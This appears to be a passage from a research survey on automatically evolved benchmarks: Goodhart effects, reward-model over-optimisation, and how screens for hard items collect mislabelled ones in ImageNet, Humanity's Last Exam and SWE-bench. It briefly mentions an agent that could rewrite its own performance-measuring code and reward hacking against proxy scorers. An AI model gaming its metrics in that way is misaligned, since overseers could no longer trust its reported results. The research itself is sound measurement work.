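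Shrinkage can change the ranking when the scorer measured some items more precisely than others. Suppose one item scores 3.0 on a single run, with an error variance of 1, and another averages 2.4 over four runs, with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinkage gives them 1.5 and 1.9, so the second item should rank higher. Without shrinkage, the search favours the items it measured least precisely. But the correction depends on knowing σV and σE, and on the errors being roughly normal.

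### When the winners are no better than average

In the normal model, a higher score always means a better item on average. With other kinds of error, this no longer holds. Suppose that the scorer is exact for 99% of candidates but gives the remaining 1% six extra points for a reason unrelated to their quality. If the builder keeps the top tenth of a large pool, the bonus hardly matters: the winners' average quality is 1.6, compared with 1.75 under an exact scorer. If the builder keeps only the top hundredth, nearly every winner has the bonus, and their average quality is 0.07, compared with 2.7 under an exact scorer. Selecting ten times harder therefore raises the winners' scores but lowers their quality almost to the pool's average.

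Keeping only one item in a thousand would bring the average back to 1.75, since the search would then be choosing the best of the items with a bonus. But an item whose bonus comes from a wrong answer key is still a bad item, even if its question is good.

Errors can also have this effect without being all-or-nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied training with a reward model, a language model trained to predict which response people would prefer. Developers use its scores to train other models. One of their theorems concerns selection alone, so it applies directly to S = V + E. It has four conditions:

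- V and E are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one huge error is almost always responsible, not two fairly large ones.
- Very high values of V are much rarer than equally high values of E. Formally, t^p × P(V > t)/P(E > t) tends to zero as t grows, for some p > 1.

Then, as the threshold t rises, the average quality of the items that score above t approaches the average quality of all items, so in the limit selection does not improve quality. An item can reach a very high score through high quality or a huge error, and the huge error is more likely. Since the error is independent of quality, items with huge errors are no better on average than the others.

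Suppose an item's quality V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer's error E follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. About one item in 22 scores above 3, and these items have an average quality of 0.9. About one in 900 scores above 10, with an average quality of 0.3. Only one in 24,000 scores above 30, and the average there is 0.1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, whereas normal errors produce only a very weak effect.

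Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is independent of quality, its tail is lighter than that of any exponential distribution, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the winners rises without limit as the threshold rises. The normal model is one such case. To find out which of their theorems applies to real reward models, they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normal. The same reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but still compatible with light tails.

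Light-tailed errors aren't enough if their size depends on the item's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality, V, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for items with V below −1 or above 1, and makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on the middling items in between. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score almost always belongs to a middling item with a large error, because items whose quality is really that high are even rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the winners' average quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the best middling items need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but they are right that the average doesn't keep rising as selection gets stricter.

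Item search probably suffers more from all-or-nothing errors than from heavy tails. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a fitness based on it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but a single fault can move an item from the bottom of the scale to the top.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. It calls the effect in the normal model **regressional**, meaning that selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. In item search, a sound but ordinary item might enter the benchmark because the stronger model happened to guess right and the weaker one wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

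In the **extremal** kind, selection reaches a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. For example, Wang and colleagues fitted EvolMathEval's weights to problems with a limited amount of irrelevant text, where more padding went with lower accuracy. In a problem that is almost all padding, low accuracy may only mean that nobody could find the question. The meaning of a high error rate can also change at the top of the difficulty scale. Among items that models solve half the time, a higher error rate usually means a harder item, but among items that no model ever solves, it may mean a broken one.

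The **causal** kind arises when someone intervenes on the basis of a correlation. Long mathematics problems tend to be hard because they need many steps. If long problems score well, a generator that receives its scores may start writing longer ones without adding steps, and length then stops being a sign of difficulty. In the most direct form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the intervention sets the measure itself and leaves the goal untouched. The agent in MetaBench-Harness could do this because it can rewrite the code that measures performance, whether or not it ever has.

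The **adversarial** kind requires another agent with its own goal. A company that supplies the generator might prefer items that suit its own models, and could train the generator to write them. Incentives can have a similar effect. If a benchmark builder pays people for every question that a model gets wrong, some will write trick questions. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story of the cobra bounty in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

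The regressional and extremal kinds can occur with a one-off filter, because both need only selection. A one-off filter limits the extremal kind to the strangest items already in its pool, while a loop can keep producing stranger ones. The causal kind needs a generator that acts on its scores. The adversarial kind usually does too, because an agent has to learn what earns a high score, but an agent that already knows the rule can write items to suit a one-off filter.

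Breeding with operators that don't read scores is an intermediate case. The operators don't act on any correlation, but padding can still build up over the rounds because the fittest items become parents, as in GeneBench. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution only in a footnote, as another form of selection pressure.

The kinds also differ in how well a correction works. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that Bayesian adjustment deals with much of the regressional kind. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change outside the familiar range. For the scorer with the six-point bonus, a correct Bayesian calculation gives an expected quality of 2.9 for an item that scores 3 and 0 for an item that scores 6. A builder who knew about the bonus could reject the highest scores, but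 one who didn't would shrink both scores by the same factor and still choose the worse item.

### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from reward models, not test items. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so they treated the judgements of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

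In the simpler of two procedures, best-of-n, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. This is a one-off filter, with the language model as generator and the proxy as scorer. The gold model then scores the winner. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of winners has moved from that of ordinary responses. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score follows

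R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), then falls and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Meanwhile the proxy's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. That makes the test a genuine prediction, and it succeeded.

Best-of-n is a fairly gentle form of selection because d grows slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at 100 candidates, the formula implies that losing the whole gain would take about five million candidates. But the proxy affects how early the peak comes. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

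The falling part of the curve matters most here, because the normal model can't produce it. Gao and colleagues derive the same reliability formula and note that, under it, the gold score would rise steadily with the proxy score. They attribute the α term partly to the regressional kind and the β term mostly to the extremal kind, in which selection pushes responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained. This is an interpretation, since the experiment measured only the curve. They don't expect the adversarial kind, because their models were too weak for it, and they warn that the formulas might fail for more capable models.

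Their second procedure used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model step by step to raise the proxy's score. It followed a different formula, R = d(α − β log d), and needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the strength of different optimisation methods. They also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh judgements at k evenly spaced points would raise the final gold score by βd log k, if α and β stayed the same throughout. Retraining would then postpone the decline but wouldn't remove the regressional part.

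*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in training methods that use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain.

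If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain why Gao's curves fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent, because the features that fool a proxy also tend to make a response worse. If so, the padding or ambiguity that raises a test item's fitness during the search can also make the item worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the result depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that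 gave the highest gold score.

With the smallest proxy and noiseless comparisons, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. By the formula, 500 times as many comparisons therefore raise the peak by only about 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation and, with noisy comparisons, fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did.

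Their theory also implies that, in best-of-n, the number of candidates worth comparing should grow roughly in proportion to the number of judgements behind the scorer. This follows because they recommend letting K grow in line with log M, and K is close to log n − 1 for large n. If this held for test items, enlarging the pool tenfold without improving the scorer would risk selecting for the scorer's mistakes.

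All these experiments selected responses to prompts, so it is still an open question whether their results hold for test items. The general pattern should carry over, since it depends only on choosing the best of many candidates with an imperfect scorer. True quality can peak and then decline while fitness keeps rising, and a better scorer should delay the peak.

The values of α and β won't carry over to item search, and the smooth curve may not either. A reward model's errors can vary gradually between responses, but an answer key is either right or wrong. Item search may therefore behave more like the example with the six-point bonus, in which quality collapsed between the top tenth and the top hundredth.

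The selection pressure in the two studies is also hard to compare. ArenaBencher writes about fifteen versions of each item, far fewer than the 60,000 responses in Gao and colleagues' largest test. But it also feeds its generator the best versions from earlier rounds, so it may move further with fifteen candidates than a one-off filter would. The difference that Gao and colleagues found between best-of-n and reinforcement learning suggests that the number of candidates alone is not a reliable measure of the pressure.

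A direct test would be fairly simple. A builder would use one generator and one scorer to select the best of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, then have experts rate the winners without seeing their scores. Plotting the ratings against pool size would show whether and where quality peaks. Repeating the test with a generator that receives its scores would show how much this feedback changes the results. AutoBencher's and ArenaBencher's human checks cover only finished items, so each gives a single point on this curve.

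## Does searching for hard items collect broken ones?

A program marks a model wrong both when an item is too hard for the model and when the answer key is wrong. A failure screen uses only these marks, so it can't tell a hard item from a broken one. The scorer with the six-point bonus was invented, but a search could exploit wrong answer keys in a real benchmark in the same way.

Suppose 5 of the hundred stair variants have wrong keys. Both models fail 4 of these, but on the fifth, one model happens to make the same mistake as the generator and is marked correct. The screen keeps fifteen variants, so 4 of the 15, or 27%, have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the original hundred. The screen removed 84 of the 95 sound variants, because at least one model solved each of them, but only 1 of the 5 broken ones.

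Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes this as

θ = πc/f.

Here f is the share of all candidates that survive the screen, π is the share of all candidates that have wrong keys, c is the share of wrong-key candidates that survive, and θ is the share of survivors that have wrong keys. (In the discrimination formula, θ stood for a model's ability instead.) For the stair variants, θ = 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.15 = 0.27.

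The identity is Bayes' theorem applied to counts, so it holds for any filter and assumes nothing about the models. The error rate rises whenever c is larger than f, that is, when broken items survive more often than items in general. Guo calls this error enrichment. Since c can't exceed 1, θ can't exceed π/f, which limits how much a mild screen can raise the error rate. If half of the candidates survive, the error rate can at most double. A builder can find f just by counting, but someone has to check answer keys to find π and c.

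### Counting wrong labels on ImageNet

Measuring enrichment requires a large set of items whose answer keys people have checked, including the items the screen would discard. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, is one of the few sets that qualify. Each image's label is its answer key, and two separate teams have relabelled all 50,000 images in the validation set. Annotators for ReImageNet drew a box around every object they noticed, while raters for the older ReaL accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed.

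Guo used ReImageNet as the main standard and counted a label as wrong if its class was not among the objects in the boxes. Guo set aside the 2% of images on which annotators were unsure, and 11.1% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo then ran 103 public image classifiers on the set. Of these, 67 were trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet labels. Guo built 482 screens from 66 of those 67, leaving out one that did not finish running in time. The screens differed in how many models had to fail and how many attempts each model got.

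One of the milder screens keeps only the images that a single ResNet-50, a standard older classifier, gets wrong. It keeps about 23.5% of images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong leaves 1,892, and 61% of those with a settled verdict have wrong labels.

Of the 48,912 images with a settled verdict, 5,410 (11.1%) have wrong labels. The all-66 screen keeps 1,833 images, of which about 1,120, or 61%, have wrong labels. The error rate rises because the screen keeps about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones, and the identity gives θ = 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375 = 0.61. The screen removed about four in five of the wrongly labelled images because at least one classifier agreed with the wrong label, perhaps because the training labels contain similar mistakes.

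Only 11% of the survivors are the kind of image a builder would want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that no classifier could name. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model could name one of the others and be marked wrong. For 71% of the survivors, at least one classifier named something that the annotators had also found in the picture.

These figures depend somewhat on which relabelling is used. For 14% of images, ReImageNet and ReaL differ on whether the label is right. The error rate is higher under ReaL, at 15.7% overall and 69% among the survivors. The enrichment is large under both, with errors 4.4 times as common among the survivors as overall under ReaL and 5.5 times under ReImageNet.

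Guo also compared the screen with a simple method of finding label errors, which selects the images whose given labels get the lowest average confidence from the classifiers. When both selected the same number of images, 58% of the simple method's selections had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the screen's, and the two selections shared 77% of their images. Building a benchmark with such a screen is therefore close to running a label-error detector and keeping the images it flags.

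### A curve for the error rate

Wrong labels became more common among the surviving items as the screens became stricter. Each time the number of survivors halved, their error rate grew by a factor of 1.34 when Guo added more models, and by a factor of 1.49 when Guo gave one model more attempts on randomly cropped versions of the image. Going from 23.5% survivors to 3.75% takes about 2.65 halvings, so a factor of 1.34 per halving would raise the initial error rate of 28% to about 60%, close to the measured 61%.

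These factors come from a power law, c = e^a × f^β, where a and β are fitted constants. For screens that add models, β is 0.58. If β were zero, wrongly labelled images would survive at the same rate however strict the screen, and halving f would double the error rate. If β were 1, they would drop out as fast as the others, and stricter screens would enrich errors no more than the mildest one does. At 0.58, each halving of f removes about a third of the wrongly labelled images that remain.

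Giving a model very many attempts at each item weakens the effect. In one set-up, an image survived only if the model failed on all 324 crops, taken at different places and scales. Among the images it had first got wrong, ResNet-50 gave the original label on at least one crop for 90% of the correctly labelled ones and 78% of the wrongly labelled ones. The 78% may be this high because some crops happened to frame a similar-looking object. Wrongly labelled images still survived 2.2 times as often as correctly labelled ones, but each halving of the pool raised the label error rate by a factor of only 1.24.

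Guo fitted the curve on the 66 classifiers, then tested it on two families of models not used in the fit: 22 models trained to match images with captions, and 14 that had first learned from much larger image collections. The predicted error rate was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, both on 213 screens built from the caption-matching models and on 181 built from the others. Two simple baselines assumed either no enrichment or survival of every wrong label, and the better of them was off by 29 points on the first set of screens and 39 on the second. This is strong evidence that the curve doesn't depend on which classifiers do the screening. But the test used the same images as the fit, so it gives little evidence about other sets of items.

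The curve did less well on other images and under other rules. The table shows replays of the screens behind three published benchmarks, along with three new screens on ImageNet-V2, a later set of 10,000 images collected by ImageNet's method.

| Screen | Wrong before screening | Survivors | Wrong among survivors, predicted | Wrong among survivors, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 11.1% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
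| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 11.1% | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 6.5% | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, one classifier fails | 11.9% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 11.9% | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 11.9% | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The large miss on ImageNet-A's rule has a fairly convincing explanation. That rule lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo allowed all 1,000, three times as many images survived (6.9%), but the label error rate among them was similar, at 28%. Offering fewer options removes many confusions between classes, about equally for correctly and wrongly labelled images. The rule therefore looks strict because few images survive it, but it is no better at picking out wrong labels. Multiple-choice tests for language models also restrict the options, so the same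 may be true of them.

On ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the curve was too optimistic about the strict screens. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels disagree with the majority of human votes, but one of the strictest screens let through 13 of the 10,000 images, and 7 of those had wrong labels. Thirteen images are too few for a precise rate, but the share is far above 0.8%. By the same identity as before, it is this high because the screen kept about 9% of the wrongly labelled images and only 0.06% of the others. Guo suggests that the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best of which misclassifies 0.8% of the test set, hardly ever fail on a correctly labelled image, so a screen has little to find except wrong labels.

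If that explanation is right, enrichment should get worse as models improve, and it tended to across the 66 ImageNet classifiers. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the mistakes made by AlexNet, the weakest classifier, and 42% of those made by the most accurate. This is mostly the same curve as before, since a better classifier leaves fewer survivors. But a screen built from current models can start at a label error rate that older models reached only in combination.

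Guo also tested questions about images, using VQA v2, which has ten human answers for each question. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions and for 66% of those that six models all failed. The ImageNet curve predicted such shares to within 1.6 points on average, but the average error grew to 7.9 points when Guo used the benchmark's own, more forgiving rule for marking answers. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong.

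Coding agents designed and ran Guo's experiments under Guo's direction. The code and per-image data are still to be released, so outsiders can't yet check the counts. But anyone with the two relabellings and a few dozen public classifiers could reproduce the central result, the 61%.

### Reasons not to be too alarmed

The ImageNet-A benchmark kept web photographs only if ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. People then selected clear images of single objects from the remaining photographs. To estimate how many labeling errors remained, Guo had one annotator label 200 of the benchmark's images without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 images the annotator could decide on, 10% had wrong labels, which is no higher than the 11.1% in ImageNet itself.

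This suggests that human selection can undo the enrichment, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval is 5% to 16%, and the annotator marked the other 60 images unclear. The rate would be 7% if all 60 were correct and 37% if all were wrong. The annotator had also missed 4 of 14 known errors in a separate check, and correcting for that raises the estimate from 10% to 14%. The error rate among the web photographs before the screen is also unknown, so there may have been fewer wrong labels to collect.

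AdVQA offers similar evidence from a different task. People wrote questions about images to try to fool a model, and two or three others then checked whether each question was answerable. Guo found less disagreement over the answers than in VQA v2, despite having expected more. In AdVQA, 10.5% of questions lacked a clear majority answer, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2.

Human cleaning doesn't always work so well. ImageNet-Hard kept images that a model failed on all 324 crops. Human cleaning removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but an estimated 14.7% of the rest were still faulty. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and Guo checked that half with a different method, comparing it against ReImageNet. By that standard, 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers.

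Even so, correcting the labels hardly changed which models ranked highest. Guo rescored all 103 models on the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only classes that the annotators had found. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The best model's accuracy changed little because its gains and losses nearly cancelled. It gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had given the same wrong label as the original answer key.

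A benchmark with many incorrect answer keys can therefore still rank models tolerably if the errors lower their scores by about the same amount. It is less useful for judging how much the models can still improve. In the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, about half of the best model's original errors were on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct, so taking its result of 62.5% at face value would overestimate its room for improvement.

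Wrong labels also do not explain all the difficulty. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing nothing but the labelled class. The 36 models that were not used in the screen averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on ImageNet as a whole. So the screen selected some truly hard images, but verification discarded more than nine-tenths of its selections.

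Running the same models again doesn't show whether the labels are correct. Guo took the images that all 66 classifiers had failed and retested the classifiers on eight new random crops. They gave the original label only 0.7% of the time, so a second screening would have kept nearly all of these images, including the broken ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Some language-model benchmarks also screen questions by whether models fail them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from experts in many academic fields and automatically tested each one on several leading models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered it correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Of about 70,000 attempts, 13,000 questions passed and went on to expert reviewers, and the published benchmark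 has 2,500.

The reviewers were supposed to check that each question had a single, objectively correct answer, but they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. This is understandable with thousands of specialist questions, though reviewers are probably most likely to miss a mistaken answer key on the questions that are hardest to verify.

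FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that 29 ± 3.7% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed work. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the method combined human review with AI-backed analysis. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that there were 321 such questions, that the literature supported about half of the answers, and that about a fifth were open to interpretation.

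One question that FutureHouse criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it. Predictions suggest that it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. A model could reasonably answer with a naturally occurring gas instead, and the screen would count that answer as a sign that the question is difficult.

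The maintainers' own review followed, and it found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole benchmark. The 18% rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues regard this stricter rule as close to FutureHouse's. If it is, much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from different counting rules.

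None of these figures shows enrichment, because nobody has published an error rate for the questions that the models answered correctly. The maintainers argue that such disagreement is normal for difficult expert-written tests, in which case the screen might have added little. But enrichment could produce rates of this size. About 18.6% of attempts passed the screen. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and four-fifths of those passed, the error rate among the questions that passed would be 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.186, or about 22%, before any expert review. The 5% is a guess, and contributors may have revised one question over several attempts, so the calculation shows only what is possible.

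### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repairs. In each, a model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code, and hidden tests serve as the answer key, checking whether the change is correct. Before the benchmark came out in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem to remove faulty tests and vague descriptions.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

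In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution needn't have. One set of tests imports a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails at once. In another 26, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't specify. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. The remaining 7 had other flaws.

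The benchmark's builders hadn't used o3's failures to choose the problems. OpenAI applied that screen afterwards to decide which problems to audit, and it worked very well for finding faults. But the audit left out the other 362 problems, so there is no baseline. If all 362 were sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, and the rate among the audited problems would be 3.6 times as high. If the 362 were as faulty as the audited problems, the two rates would be the same.

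The first case is probably closer to the truth, since tests that reject correct solutions should make models fail. But models sometimes pass them anyway. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible, and it found signs that the model had seen the code or its release notes in training. A model that remembers the name get_annotation can pass a test that it couldn't pass by working from the problem description alone.

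OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited a whole benchmark, the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents inspected these more closely, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The true share could be higher, because nobody closely examined the unflagged tasks.

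The best models passed 80.3% of the same tasks. If 30% are broken, then at least 10% must be both broken and passed. Some of these have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete repair. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. A search for hard items would tend to discard such tasks, because models pass them. Screening for failures therefore collects tasks that reject right answers and removes tasks that accept wrong ones, and measuring its total effect on quality requires counting both.

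### MMLU and the fitted scale

MMLU's multiple-choice questions came from existing exams and study materials, and were not filtered to keep the ones models got wrong. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of them by hand for a set called MMLU-Redux and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error. This is a baseline error rate for a mix of questions that models find easy and hard.

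The discrimination formula from item response theory, used in educational testing, can place all these MMLU questions on one scale of difficulty. Questions with flagged answer keys come out much harder than the rest, so a search that rewarded difficulty on MMLU would favour broken questions. This is evidence that searching for hard items can collect broken ones, even though MMLU's builders never ran such a search.

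The same fit can help to tell broken questions from hard ones, which a failure screen can't. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is B, but it is keyed as C. Strong models choose B and are always marked wrong, while weak models guess and match the key a quarter of the time. Success then falls as ability rises, whereas on a sound question it rises. The fitted discrimination will be negative, or close to zero if the program doesn't allow negative values.

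Low discrimination also exaggerates the fitted difficulty. Suppose models of average ability, set at zero on the scale, match the answer key 10% of the time on each of two items. If the first item has a discrimination of 2, its difficulty b is ln 9 / 2, or 1.1 units above average. If the second has a discrimination of 0.5, its difficulty is ln 9 / 0.5, or 4.4 units. Average models do equally badly on both items, but stronger models do much better only on the first. A builder could therefore have items with high difficulty and low discrimination checked first. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding that many low-discrimination items in existing benchmarks were mislabelled.

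The method can't distinguish a very hard question from a broken one if no model ever matches the key, because there is then no rise or fall in success to fit. Those are the questions that matter most for a failure screen. The method also needs answers from far more models than a typical loop runs. And it fails when strong models make the same mistake as the generator, as with the stair problem whose key was 63, because the wrong key then appears to discriminate well.

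### From one screen to many rounds

Guo's experiments are the clearest evidence that screening for hard items raises the share of broken ones, because they include error rates before and after screening. The MMLU evidence supports the same mechanism, but it has a baseline error rate and no screen. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified both have many errors, but the evidence doesn't show how many the screen added. None of these cases involved a program that bred new items from the survivors.

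The effect of breeding on the share of broken items depends on whether variants inherit their parents' faults. In the stair round, the failure screen kept 80% of the broken variants and 11.6% of the sound ones. If these rates stayed the same and every variant were broken or sound like its parent, broken items would make up 27% of the survivors after one round, 72% after two and 95% after three. If the program instead computed a new key for every variant, with the original 5% error rate, the share would be 27% after every round.

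Enrichment also depends on how well the generator writes hard questions with correct keys. If half of the sound variants in the second round were hard enough to survive, the 72% would fall to 37%. Enrichment is worst when the models can solve nearly all the sound questions the generator writes, which is more likely as models improve.

Two existing loops have much lower reported error rates than these examples. People who checked AutoBencher's items judged about 5% wrong, and those who checked ArenaBencher's evolved mathematics items rated 96 of 100 correct. AutoBencher writes the final questions after choosing their topic, which prevents it, perhaps unintentionally, from selecting a question because its key is wrong. A single wrong key can only make its topic look slightly harder. AutoBencher also takes its keys from source articles or code, which keeps π low.

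ArenaBencher does select individual items, so its 4% error rate is more surprising, even though its judge removes some faulty versions beforehand. But Liu and colleagues checked only the winning versions. The loop keeps about one version in fifteen, so the identity allows any error rate of about 0.3% or more among all versions, and the 4% might reflect no enrichment or more than a tenfold increase.

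Scoring by regret, as the stair round does, would avoid most of the errors a failure screen collects, but not those the stronger model shares with the generator.

With a modest amount of checking, builders could find out whether their own loops collect broken items. In each round, people would check the answer keys of a random sample of candidates and a random sample of survivors, without knowing which was which. A hundred of each would be plenty to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 27%, but too few to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. Checking only the survivors, as most of the audits above did, would show their error rate but not how much of it came from the search.

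## Do evolved items favour or punish the models in the loop?

A benchmark can have a correct answer key for every item and still be unfair to some of the models it compares. LLM-EBG, which evolves numerical problems, needs no answer keys because a computer can check directly which of two methods found the lower value. Its search could still produce problems that make either method look better.

Each problem in *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* is a formula in five variables, and both methods search for the values that minimise it. Each method runs twenty times, and the program ranks the forty results from best to worst. The fitness is the favoured method's share of the sum of all the ranks, plus a penalty if that method's best result is negative. Lower fitness is better, and the minimum is 210/820, or 0.256, which occurs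 when the favoured method takes the top twenty places.

The search reached this value in eight of ten runs for the genetic algorithm and nine of ten for differential evolution. Differential evolution generally does better on problems like these, and independently written formulas included ones that suited it in all ten runs, but ones that suited the genetic algorithm in only three. Evolution therefore helped most when the aim was to reverse the usual order. The fitness ignores the size of the win, so one run for the genetic algorithm counted as a success even though the two methods' best results were identical to three decimal places (0.270).

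The evolved problems that favour the genetic algorithm are much steeper in some directions than in others, and on one of them differential evolution tended to settle early on a poor solution. These findings are useful for improving differential evolution, but not for ranking the two methods.

### Filtering against one model

Builders of language-model benchmarks who use a failure screen, keeping only the items that a given model fails, can unintentionally rank that model below an equally able one. Suppose models A and B each fail 20% of a pool of sound items, independently of each other. If the builder keeps only the items that A fails, A scores zero on them and B scores 80%.

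Real models share many of their failures, so the effect should be smaller. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured it with 18 language models and four datasets. They used the filtering method AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the procedure on the rest. They filtered the datasets with each of the 18 models in turn as the loop model, then tested all 18 on the filtered sets.

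Stronger loop models produced harder tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. But the models' ranking depended on which loop model was used. A tested model that came from the same pretrained model as the loop model usually fell several places and never rose.

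Phang and colleagues offer a milder explanation for the unstable rankings, which is that models scoring near chance change places by luck. This is plausible, because all the MNLI scores ended up between about 35% and 45%, and if 500 items were left, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 2.2 points. But luck would have moved some of the middling models up, so it doesn't explain why models fell on the tests filtered with their own relatives.

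The filter also kept a disproportionate share of examples on which human annotators disagreed, much as failure screens collect wrong keys.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa-Large was the live model that people tried to fool in the second and third rounds. Most other models scored at about chance on those rounds, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. Difficulty alone would leave a model guessing, so a score below chance suggests that the questions exploit RoBERTa-Large's particular mistakes. However, the evidence is limited because only two of the 18 models had served as live models in the collections they examined.

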